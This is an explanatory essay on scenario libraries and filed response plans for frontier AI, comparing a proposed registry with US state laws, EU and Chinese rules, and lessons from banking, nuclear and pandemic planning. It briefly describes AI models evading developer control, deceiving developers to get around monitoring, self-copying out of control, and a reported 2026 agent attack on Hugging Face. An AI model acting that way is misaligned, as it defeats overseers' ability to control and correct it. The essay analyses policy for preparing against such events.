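# How scenario libraries and filed response plans fail: wrong scenarios, plans on paper only, and capture

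## What are scenario libraries and filed response plans?

A scenario library is a public authority's set of hypothetical emergencies that companies must plan for. A filed response plan is a document in which a company tells the authority which events would make the company act, what it would do, and what people, money or equipment it would use. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants, oil tankers and offshore platforms already use versions of this arrangement, and some have done so for decades. Since 2025, legislators have been writing parts of it into law for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

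People in an emergency have little time to work out what to do, and even less to find out what everyone else is doing. A plan made beforehand saves some of that time. How much it saves depends on whether the emergency resembles one in the library and whether the company can do what it wrote down.

### The Scenario Response Registry

Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, has proposed a full regime of this kind for AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). Mengesha first criticizes the safety policies that AI developers already publish. Those policies deal almost entirely with prevention, through tests for dangerous capabilities and rules for holding back a model that fails them. They contain plenty of triggers, which are observable events or measurements at which a planned action begins, but these are internal to each company. No developer knows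 what its competitors, its cloud provider or the government would do once its own trigger fired, and in a crisis they would all be discussing this for the first time.

Mengesha thinks this ignorance also makes everyone invest too little in preparation, and cites laboratory games about climate change as evidence. Each player in these games decides how much to pay towards averting a disaster, which happens if the group's total falls short of a threshold. When players do not know the threshold, they pay far less, even if they would like to cooperate. This evidence applies only loosely to AI, because a registry would mostly tell companies about one another's intentions, not about where disaster begins.

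A public authority would maintain the registry. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the library's scenarios and write the rubric that auditors would use on the plans. The scenarios would cover technical failures, social and economic shocks, and security incidents, and each would specify the harm that might follow. Mengesha doesn't say who would appoint the panel, which matters because the panel decides what everyone else has to prepare for.

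AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file response plans. In each plan, the filer commits to a specific action if a specific threshold is crossed, and lists the resources it has set aside for that action. A standard format and a time stamp let the authority compare plans. They also make it harder for filers to engage in what economists call cheap talk, announcing commitments that require no sacrifice and that nobody expects them to honour.

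No single company could compare the filed plans on its own. Suppose a developer writes in its plan for a stolen model that cloud providers will shut down the illicit copies within an hour, while the largest cloud provider writes in its own plan that it will suspend a customer only on a court order. Each plan looks sensible alone, and only someone who has both would notice that they fail together. The registry's staff would look for such gaps and overlaps and suggest changes, which Mengesha calls harmonisation. The library could be open to a wide readership, while only the parties concerned and the authority could see the filings and the analysis of them.

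Drills and real incidents then show what to correct in the library, and the loop starts again. Many industrial firms already keep a risk register, a list of known hazards with a likelihood, a severity and a responsible person for each. Mengesha presents the registry as building on that practice, except that filers must plan for failures nobody has yet seen.

Mengesha proposes several incentives for companies to file honestly. Filers with better plans could receive lighter regulatory treatment, access to publicly funded computing power, or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond or take out some form of insurance, and lose the money if it failed to act when one of its declared triggers was met. The authority would keep re-scoring each filer and use the score to decide how closely auditors examine the company and how much capital it must hold.

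This is a sketch that doesn't specify the bond's size, the scoring formula or who decides whether a trigger has been met. The bond also gives a company a reason to write a trigger so vague or extreme that nobody can ever show it was met, because the company stands to lose money if it misses its own trigger. Mengesha lists "strategic under-specification" among the conditions that any workable scheme must survive, but doesn't explain how the bond would survive it.

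A minimum version needs only a curated set of scenarios, some willing filers, a body to review the filings, and regular tabletop exercises (drills in which participants talk through a scenario). It has no bonds or legal compulsion. Mengesha answers the objection that nothing would then guarantee compliance by arguing that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need time to learn. The supporting example is the International Health Regulations, which require states to report dangerous outbreaks. States' capacity has lagged behind their formal commitments under the regulations, and Mengesha takes this as a reason to start building early. The example supports the worry about compliance at least as well, since governments agreed to things they could not do.

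Mengesha concedes four ways in which the registry could fail:

- *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the scenarios in the library and the emergencies that can happen. The set may be too narrow to catch dangers that cross from one field into another, or so broad that nobody can prepare properly for any of it.
- *False confidence* is a belief in readiness that the existence of a plan does not justify. Filers may come to treat the plan as the preparation.
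- *Performative compliance* means meeting the duty to file without the capacity, or without the intent, to do what the filing says.
- *Regulatory capture* is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Companies may press for a narrower list of threats. Mengesha adds a bureaucratic version, in which officials press for a wider list because it enlarges their jurisdiction.

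The proposed remedy is to build in regular review and keep revising the design. Mengesha does not estimate how likely any of the four problems is, which would be hard to do for an institution that does not exist. The older industries do have a record of all four.

### Scenario, plan, capacity, proof

People who talk about "having a plan" often confuse four different things. One of Mengesha's example emergencies helps distinguish them. In it, an AI model copies itself out of its developer's control but does not go on to improve itself, so nobody can tell how dangerous the situation is.

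That description is the scenario. The plan might be a page in a cloud provider's filing that commits its duty team to find the accounts running the model and suspend them within two hours of notice from the developer. The provider has the capacity to carry out the plan if a duty team is awake at three on a Sunday morning, its tools can tell this model from the thousands of other programs on the same machines, and its customer contracts allow a suspension. Proof is evidence that would convince a sceptical outsider that the capacity exists. An unannounced drill, started and timed by the authority, would be fairly good proof, while a signed statement from the provider's head of security would be rather poor proof.

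Completing one step in this chain does not guarantee the next. Filed plans show a regulator only that companies can write plans. To learn whether those companies have the capacity to respond, the regulator needs other evidence.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal AI law from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, distinguishes compliance checks from adequacy checks. A compliance check establishes whether a developer follows its own published framework, while an adequacy check establishes whether that framework is good enough. A company with an undemanding framework can pass an audit every year if the audit checks only compliance. The proposal would eventually let accredited private firms help with compliance checks, but would never let the government delegate the judgement of adequacy.

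### What AI law requires so far

California was the first US state to legislate. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

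Such a company must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a public account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies based on its assessments, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The eighth topic, "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a response plan. The company must describe its general approach but doesn't have to say what it would do in any particular emergency, or with what resources.

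The Legislature did write something like a scenario list, though, inside its definition of catastrophic risk. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
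- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These are very wide categories. A scenario in Mengesha's sense would add what the model did, who noticed, who else was affected and what harm might follow. SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to include these details. There is also no routine for revising the categories. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but this requirement does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk".

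The company must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies. The company must also report any critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

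The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that harm has already happened. Stolen or altered model weights count only if someone dies or is injured as a result, and the same goes for a loss of control. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't require any other kind of near miss to be reported to the Office. That is a pity, because near misses are some of the best material for a scenario library.

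Under SB 53, the Office must review incident reports, but nobody is assigned to approve a company's framework and no official is given the power to order a drill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false statement, failing to report an incident, and breaching the company's own framework. A false statement is not penalized if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

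Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rest on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was arguing against making SB 53 the national model, but the text of the statute supports it on this point. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues view the law more favorably in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see a law meant to generate evidence, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasons for it, and public bodies verify the claims. In November 2026, they still listed the level of detail required in a framework among the choices California had to make. The "trust" part of the law is therefore in place, but verification depends heavily on what the state does next.

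New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, repeats most of SB 53 word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter in places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten topics. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. They need that office's agreement to set their own schedule for the internal-use summaries. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or run a frontier model in the state. The statement covers company names, addresses, owners and contact people, but nothing about emergencies.

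According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, the office can make rules that add reporting or publication requirements in the interest of safety and transparency. These might conceivably include plans for named scenarios, so New York could perhaps move part of the way towards a registry without a new statute. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a date the legal database Public.Law still showed when it checked the code on 10 November 2026.

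Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* has the same line about identifying and responding to critical safety incidents among its framework topics. According to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers will send their internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency and must report incidents to that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours.

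Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Neither California nor New York has this requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this outside check with the earlier laws' reliance on documents that developers write themselves. The auditor will check whether the company follows its own framework, so a weak framework could pass. Most of the Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the later date for the framework duty too. In December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in force.

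The European Union has taken a different legal route to a similar document. Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, dated July 2025, is voluntary. But a company that signs can use the Code to show that it meets binding duties under the EU's AI Act, while a company that does not sign must show this some other way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The Code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of human behaviour. SB 53's definition has no equivalent to the last risk.

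For these risks the company writes a Safety and Security Framework with tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what current models can do, and the company estimates when it will pass the highest tier so that the authorities have time to prepare. The Code also uses the phrase "trigger points", but there it means moments when the company runs more tests. The company must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

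China has the closest thing, in form, to a scenario library. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as events to monitor and prevent. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories with four levels of severity, and propose measures for companies to take in each of the four phases in the country's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

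The list has limited value, however, because the guidelines aren't binding and the committee took the ten categories from an existing national standard instead of developing them for frontier models. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current measures aim mostly at harmful content and ordinary security problems, with catastrophe a secondary concern. They want regulators to require capability thresholds with safety measures promised in advance for each, which Western developers already publish. These requirements would be mainly preventive, and Zhang and colleagues say they care more about prevention than about emergency response, which is the purpose of Mengesha's proposed registry.

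None of the five regimes amounts to a registry, because none has a library of worked-out scenarios with a plan to file against each. The main duties fall on AI developers and providers, so the authorities can't compare their plans with matching ones from cloud companies, infrastructure operators or government agencies. All five regimes split the choice of scenarios in roughly the same way. Legislators, the drafters of a code or a standards committee pick the broad categories, and the company decides what an emergency within a category would look like.

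Older industries divide the work differently. In a stress test, which calculates how a bank would fare in a prescribed adverse scenario, the US Federal Reserve writes the scenario and also runs its own models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies the kind of attackers that a power plant's guards must be able to defeat, then sends a mock assault team to test the guards. US oil-spill rules require a company to plan for a worst-case discharge; regulators define the worst case and the company calculates the volume. Britain asks each offshore operator for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is acceptably safe. The nuclear and oil-spill regimes include drills run by officials, but no AI regime in force in December 2026 does.

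| Regime | Who writes the scenarios | Who writes the plan | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario Response Registry (proposed) | Independent panel with rotating members | Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators, agencies | The registry's staff and auditors, with drills |
| US state AI laws (California; New York and Illinois from 2027) | Legislators set categories; the developer fills them in | Developer | Nobody approves it; the Attorney General can sue; Illinois adds an outside auditor from 2028 |
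| EU Code of Practice | The Code's drafters name four risks; the company sets the tiers | Company | The European Commission's AI Office |
| China's AI emergency guidelines | National standards committee | Service provider | Guidance only, with no approval step of its own |
| US bank stress tests | Federal Reserve | Bank (its capital plan) | Federal Reserve, using its own models |
| US nuclear plant security | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Plant operator | The Commission, with mock attacks |
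| US oil-spill response | Regulators define the worst case; the company calculates it | Company | Federal agencies, by review and by unannounced exercises |
| UK offshore safety cases | Operator identifies its own hazards | Operator | Safety regulator, which must accept the case |

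## How can a scenario set be too narrow?

Every scenario library leaves out some emergencies, because nobody can list them all. Experiments on how people read lists of possible failures suggest that readers don't keep such omissions in mind or reserve effort for surprises, which makes the omissions matter more.

### Causes missing from the list

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system could fail. They put the failure at the top, draw branches beneath it for the broad causes, and divide these into more specific ones. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people judge such a diagram when some of its branches are missing, using the example of a car that won't start.

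One group of students saw a full tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three named branches plus the catch-all. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

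*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same researchers, gives the figures. People with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. Removing those three branches doesn't change how often they cause failures, so people who saw the shorter tree should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Most of the 39% went to the branches still listed, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

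| Who estimated | Branches missing from their tree | Share that "all other problems" should have had | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share into the catch-all, while students with the same tree moved 16%. Expertise apparently helped, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. However, the samples are small, and the mechanics still left more than half of the missing share out of the catch-all.

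In a further study, people with a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. This is worse than misjudging the proportions, because an official with an incomplete library might underestimate the total danger and spend too little on every kind of preparation.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people overlooked causes missing from a fault tree because those causes didn't come to mind, not because they trusted whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The study varied how credible the tree's source appeared and separately looked at which causes people could come up with. A disclaimer at the front of a scenario library is therefore unlikely to do much good. The students in the original experiment had one in front of them and still overlooked the missing causes.

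Members of a panel choosing AI scenarios would know far less about AI emergencies than mechanics know about cars, though they would have months rather than minutes and could consult widely. The methods AI companies describe also depend heavily on what people happen to think of. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

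### Preparing for a familiar crisis

The events people imagine most easily are usually ones that have already happened. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who in the early 1960s studied people living and working on flood plains. Kates found that they didn't think it worth worrying about losses greater than those from the floods they remembered. He blamed an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Fukushima's planners, too, assumed a tsunami much smaller than the one that came in 2011.

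Britain made a similar mistake with pandemics, although many of its scientists knew better. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's one pandemic strategy, written in 2011, covered only influenza.

Planning for flu was sensible, but planners treated it as the whole problem. Hallett calls the flu risk significant, and there had been a flu pandemic as recently as 2009. But the inquiry also found that a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable", as The National (2024) reported. A coronavirus had already caused the SARS outbreak of 2003.

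This left the government without a system it would have needed for a different virus, one that it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. The strategy also had little on how to prevent an outbreak from spreading, whether a response was proportionate, or how it might affect the economy and society. Officials virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid arrived. In March 2020 ministers ordered people to stay at home, a step that Hallett describes as "hitherto unimaginable". If planners had imagined it in 2011, they could at least have started working out what to do about schools, wages and people living alone.

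The strategy lasted nine years partly because the people around it had little reason or opportunity to object. According to Hallett, advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, and groupthink often weakened their advice. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and failed to question it. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that a government review praised Britain's "world-leading capabilities" a year before the pandemic.

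The disaster also had causes other than the choice of scenario. Public services were already running close to capacity, and the institutions responsible for emergencies were confusingly organised. Hallett thinks Britain was unready for any catastrophic emergency, so a severe flu pandemic would probably have gone badly too. Nobody knows how many of the country's estimated 230,000 Covid deaths a wider set of scenarios would have prevented.

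Hallett recommends a new strategy and a UK-wide exercise at least every three years to test it. Such exercises would have tested the 2011 strategy several times before Covid, although an exercise about another flu outbreak might have missed the same gaps. Three years would also be a long wait for AI, because a scenario library written in 2023 would have predated most of the autonomous agents that companies now sell.

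### Emergencies that cross categories

A scenario library can include every familiar danger and still miss what happens when several combine. The frontier AI frameworks that Mengesha examined mostly set separate thresholds for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting outside human control. Mengesha describes the triggers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as "siloed by hazard category".

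One of Mengesha's examples is a cyberattack that compromises biosafety in research laboratories. Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack a university's network and accidentally disable the systems that restrict access to a laboratory and warn staff about leaks. The attack may be too crude to meet the developer's cyber threshold. The biological threshold covers help with making weapons, which the model didn't provide. The threshold for loss of control doesn't apply either, because the model followed its users' instructions throughout. A dangerous pathogen could escape without any of the developer's thresholds being met.

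California's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar gap. It covers expert-level help with a biological weapon and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. In this incident, people directed the attack and no biological weapon was involved, so it would arguably fall outside the definition even if more than 50 people died.

A narrow scenario set can miss Mengesha's other examples for different reasons. People might use AI agents to commit or assist crimes on a huge scale, with no single crime bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Vulnerable users might suffer serious psychological harm from months of conversation with a model, with no particular day when an emergency began. A threshold based on what a model can do in a test, or on the damage from a single incident, is a poor way to detect harm that builds up gradually.

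These cases are hypothetical, and Mengesha doesn't estimate how often they would occur. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, an event that was both a cyberattack and a failure of control. Slovic and colleagues describe another example from nuclear power, an older industry. The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but their control cables ran so close together that one fire damaged all five systems.

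Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Suppose each of the five systems has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is (1/100)^5, or one in ten billion. But if a single fire can destroy all of them, the chance is at least as high as the chance of that fire. Someone who assesses each system separately can therefore greatly underestimate the chance of losing all five, even if each individual estimate is correct.

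To cover combined incidents, planners could look for resources that several responses depend on, such as one cloud provider, one group of specialists or one communications network, and write scenarios in which that shared resource fails. This would be more practical than trying to write a scenario for every combination, which they can't do. The ten categories of AI incident in China's guidelines already make 45 possible pairs.

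### Scenarios that everybody knows in advance

A regulator who finds a good scenario may be tempted to keep using it. A US regulator did this before 2008 with the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee much of America's mortgage debt. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, reconstructs what went wrong.

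Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight in 1992 and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The two companies would need enough capital to absorb their losses through ten years of bad conditions. The regulator took almost a decade to build the test, which came into force in 2002. Three well-known economists concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard.

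The test used a statistical model to predict how many homeowners would default or repay early, based on their loans and on changes in house prices and interest rates. The regulator ran the companies' existing mortgages through this model under an adverse scenario. In that scenario, house prices followed the path they had taken in one group of southern states from 1984 to 1993, after a regional slump.

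Both companies passed the test in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of them as insolvent, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

The house-price scenario was too mild. Prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in the test and by 18% in the actual crash. The scenario also had prices rising for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default. But Frame and colleagues don't think a regulator should choose a scenario so extreme that no company could fail, because the cost of holding that much capital might exceed the benefit.

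The model was also out of date. The regulator had estimated it from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997, and never re-estimated it or added new variables, even though lenders were changing their standards. Actual defaults during the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted. When Frame and colleagues updated the model every quarter and added variables such as borrowers' credit scores, it showed a shortage of capital a year earlier than the original did. When they also used the actual fall in house prices as the scenario, the shortage appeared by the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue.

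The regulator also assumed that neither company would take on new business. This simplified the calculation, but mortgages issued in 2007 and 2008 were the main reason the companies failed. AI regulators could easily repeat the error by asking companies to plan only for the models they have already released.

The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required so little capital that it rarely mattered. From 2003 to 2007, Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2%, while a simpler legal minimum required between 3% and 4.5%. The companies therefore had little reason to game the test by taking on more of the risks it missed, and Frame and colleagues' explanation doesn't require that they did.

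The law required the regulator to disclose the model in full, so it published every scenario, equation and estimate in the government's official journal. Frame and colleagues suggest that publication also made any substantial change administratively cumbersome, which may be why the regulator left the model alone. A public library of AI scenarios would face the same risk if every revision needed a long legal procedure.

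### The argument over secret stress tests

Gaming is a more serious worry in the Federal Reserve's stress tests of large banks, because the results help determine how much capital those banks must hold. For years the Fed published its scenarios but described its models only in outline. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, a commentary from 2016, argued that banks would try to forecast the scenarios, work out the models, and arrange their balance sheets to look good on the reporting day. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group that had called for more disclosure, wanted the Fed to prove that gaming was happening. The commentators found this demand odd, because banks employ many people to help them pass with as little capital as possible.

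Banks can also fairly complain that they may prepare carefully and still fail the test, at great cost, because the regulator's model treats some asset more harshly than they expected. Leitner and Williams (2023) model this conflict mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their model, a bank knows more about its own risks than the regulator does, and the regulator decides how much to reveal about its test.

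Suppose a bank can make safe business loans that would earn it $2 million and benefit the public. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the regulator's secret model will treat these loans as dangerous, in which case the bank will fail the test and lose $10 million. The expected loss is 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million. That is more than the profit, so the bank doesn't make the loans.

Now suppose the regulator reveals the model. If the loans pass, the bank can make them without fear. But the bank may also discover that the model treats another investment as safe when the bank knows it is risky. It can then buy as much of that investment as the test allows and pass comfortably. Secrecy would have discouraged this, because the bank couldn't have been sure that the regulator had overlooked the risk.

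The regulator can keep the model secret and make the test easier. If this cuts the chance of failure in the example from 30% to 10%, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the bank makes the loans. An easier test also lets more risk through. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure can still be best, for instance when banks have a high appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital would do little damage. Their result is theoretical, so it identifies what a regulator should weigh but doesn't determine how much the Fed should publish.

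Some evidence supports at least part of the banks' complaint. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary of the research for a wider audience, notes that banks lend less when they are uncertain about regulation.

The dispute has recently moved in the banks' favour. Banking and business groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it had to let the public comment on its models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models in detail and seek comment on them, and it also requested comment on its draft scenarios for the 2026 test. Fed governor Michael Barr voted against the plan. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider the comments on its models before calculating new requirements.

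Publishing a model is probably riskier than publishing a scenario. A regulator can write a new scenario every year and measure banks' holdings on a date before the scenario comes out, so banks can't rearrange their holdings to suit it. A model usually stays in use longer, so banks can keep exploiting any blind spot they find in it.

Disclosure may also make banks more alike. *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017), a preliminary theoretical paper, models a regulator who sometimes mistakes sound banks for risky ones. Banks respond by choosing whatever the regulator regards as safe, and the financial system becomes less diversified. AI companies could do something similar if they all copied the plan that had earned a competitor a good score, and they would then share any flaw in it.

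Companies need to know what they are planning for, so a scenario library can't be entirely secret, but the authority could publish a basic scenario and withhold the details it will use in a drill. For example, it might tell companies to prepare for a theft of model weights without revealing whether the thief is an employee, whether the theft happens on a public holiday, or whether the usual contact at the cloud provider answers the phone. Companies would then gain less from rehearsing a single version of events.

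### Working backwards from failure

Firms can also find scenarios through reverse stress testing, in which they start with the damage, such as a bank running out of capital, and work back to the events that could cause it. In an ordinary stress test, they start with a bad event and calculate the damage. British regulators have required many financial firms to run reverse tests since 2010.

Starting from a disastrous outcome and working backward to its causes has advantages over using a fixed scenario. The planner can't stop at the worst event in living memory if that event wouldn't sink the company. Each company also gets different scenarios because it has different weaknesses, so the whole industry is less likely to prepare for the same one. An AI developer might start from the theft of its most capable model going unnoticed for a month, then ask which alarms, people and records would all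 have to fail for that to happen.

A reverse test can correct a scenario that is too mild, but its result still depends on the model used to estimate the damage. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have calculated how far house prices had to fall before each company ran out of capital. It could then have asked whether such a fall was plausible, instead of relying on an 11% decline taken from another time and place. But it would presumably have used the same outdated model, which greatly underestimated defaults, and so would have greatly overestimated the size of the crash the companies could survive.

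People running a reverse stress test can also leave out causes without noticing, as the fault-tree experiment suggests. A fault tree likewise starts with a failure and works back to its causes, and people who looked at an incomplete one hardly noticed what was missing. A company that would prefer not to find anything alarming could also choose a route to failure so far-fetched that nobody expects it to prepare.

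### Looking for failures of control

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, gives planners more help in finding causes. Engineers use it in aviation, cars, rail and defence. They treat accidents as failures of control, which can happen when all the components work as intended but interact badly.

Mylius describes four stages. The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, including the instructions each controller gives and the information that comes back. A controller might be a person, a team, software or an AI agent. Next, the analysts ask how each instruction could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe instruction.

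The questions at the third stage are the same for every instruction. For example, a cloud provider that must suspend an account running a stolen AI model might not do so. It might suspend the wrong account and shut down a hospital's software. It might act after the thief has copied the model elsewhere, or lift the suspension too soon. A planner who had thought only about whether the provider would act would find three more scenarios this way.

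The method suits emergencies that cross categories because it maps connections between people and systems instead of sorting dangers by subject. Mylius recommends using it alongside capability thresholds and emergency procedures, or to check what they cover. The method takes a lot of work, but he suggests that language models could do some of the analysis and save experts time. Human reviewers would still have to judge whether the models had missed something.

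Some practical evidence supports STPA. Google had two engineers spend five months, part-time, using it to study the reliability of the company's own services. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is an impressive result for so little work, but it is the company's own judgement in hindsight, with no comparison to equally good engineers using another method. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis "may" miss. A stronger test would have separate teams examine the same system using different methods and count what each team found.

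STPA also depends on choices people make at the start. If nobody lists psychological harm to users among the losses, the analysts have no reason to look for its causes. If a developer maps only itself, it will miss a conflict between its plan and a cloud provider's. The authority running a registry could draw a larger map that included both, but it would then have many scenarios to handle. Asking four questions about each of 50 instructions gives 200 possible failures before anyone looks for causes.

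## How can a scenario set be too broad?

A careful search for hazards produces more scenarios than any company can prepare for. The fifteen disasters on an official U.S. list from 2004 can be combined into 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. Varying the details of a single scenario adds more. Ten yes-or-no questions about the theft of an AI model, such as whether the thief works for the developer, give 1,024 versions of that theft.

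A broad scenario set is hard to maintain partly because every scenario needs a trigger and someone to watch for it. Mengesha notes that setting thresholds takes a lot of effort at the start, and that indicators need money and specialist staff for as long as they are in use. Without that support, the indicators become periodic check-ins that give no early warning. A company can make a named person responsible for each of five triggers, but if it has 200, they will probably be listed in a spreadsheet and not monitored.

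A single scenario can also be too broad. "AI causes serious disruption to society" covers many emergencies, but a duty officer can't tell from it when to wake the chief executive. The officer can check a narrower scenario, such as "Someone outside the company is running our unreleased model."

A company that must file 60 plans will be tempted to write one and reuse it under different titles. Its instructions, such as convening the crisis team, assessing the situation and informing stakeholders, will be reasonable in any emergency but too general to help much. If the company can run three drills a year, it will also need 20 years to rehearse all 60 plans, and by then most of the people from the first drill will have left.

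### A model of library size

An invented example shows how coverage and practice pull against each other. Suppose the next crisis has a 30% chance of being of the commonest type, a 21% chance of being of the second commonest, and so on, with each type 70% as likely as the one before. Type i then has probability 0.3 × 0.7^(i−1). A library of the n likeliest types includes the next crisis with probability

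C(n) = 1 − 0.7^n

Suppose also that a company has six days a year for drills and divides them equally among its plans. A plan that nobody has practised never works, and each day of practice removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. With n plans, each gets 6/n days and works with probability

q(n) = 1 − e^(−6/n)

The chance that the library includes the next crisis and that the plan for it works is C(n) × q(n).

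| Scenarios in the library | Chance that the next crisis is included, C(n) | Chance that a practised plan works, q(n) | Chance of both | Value if skills half transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The company does best with four scenarios. A set of twenty includes almost every crisis, but leaves the company so badly rehearsed that it would do slightly better with one. Doubling the drill budget from six days to twelve only raises the best number of scenarios from four to six and the chance of success from 0.59 to 0.76.

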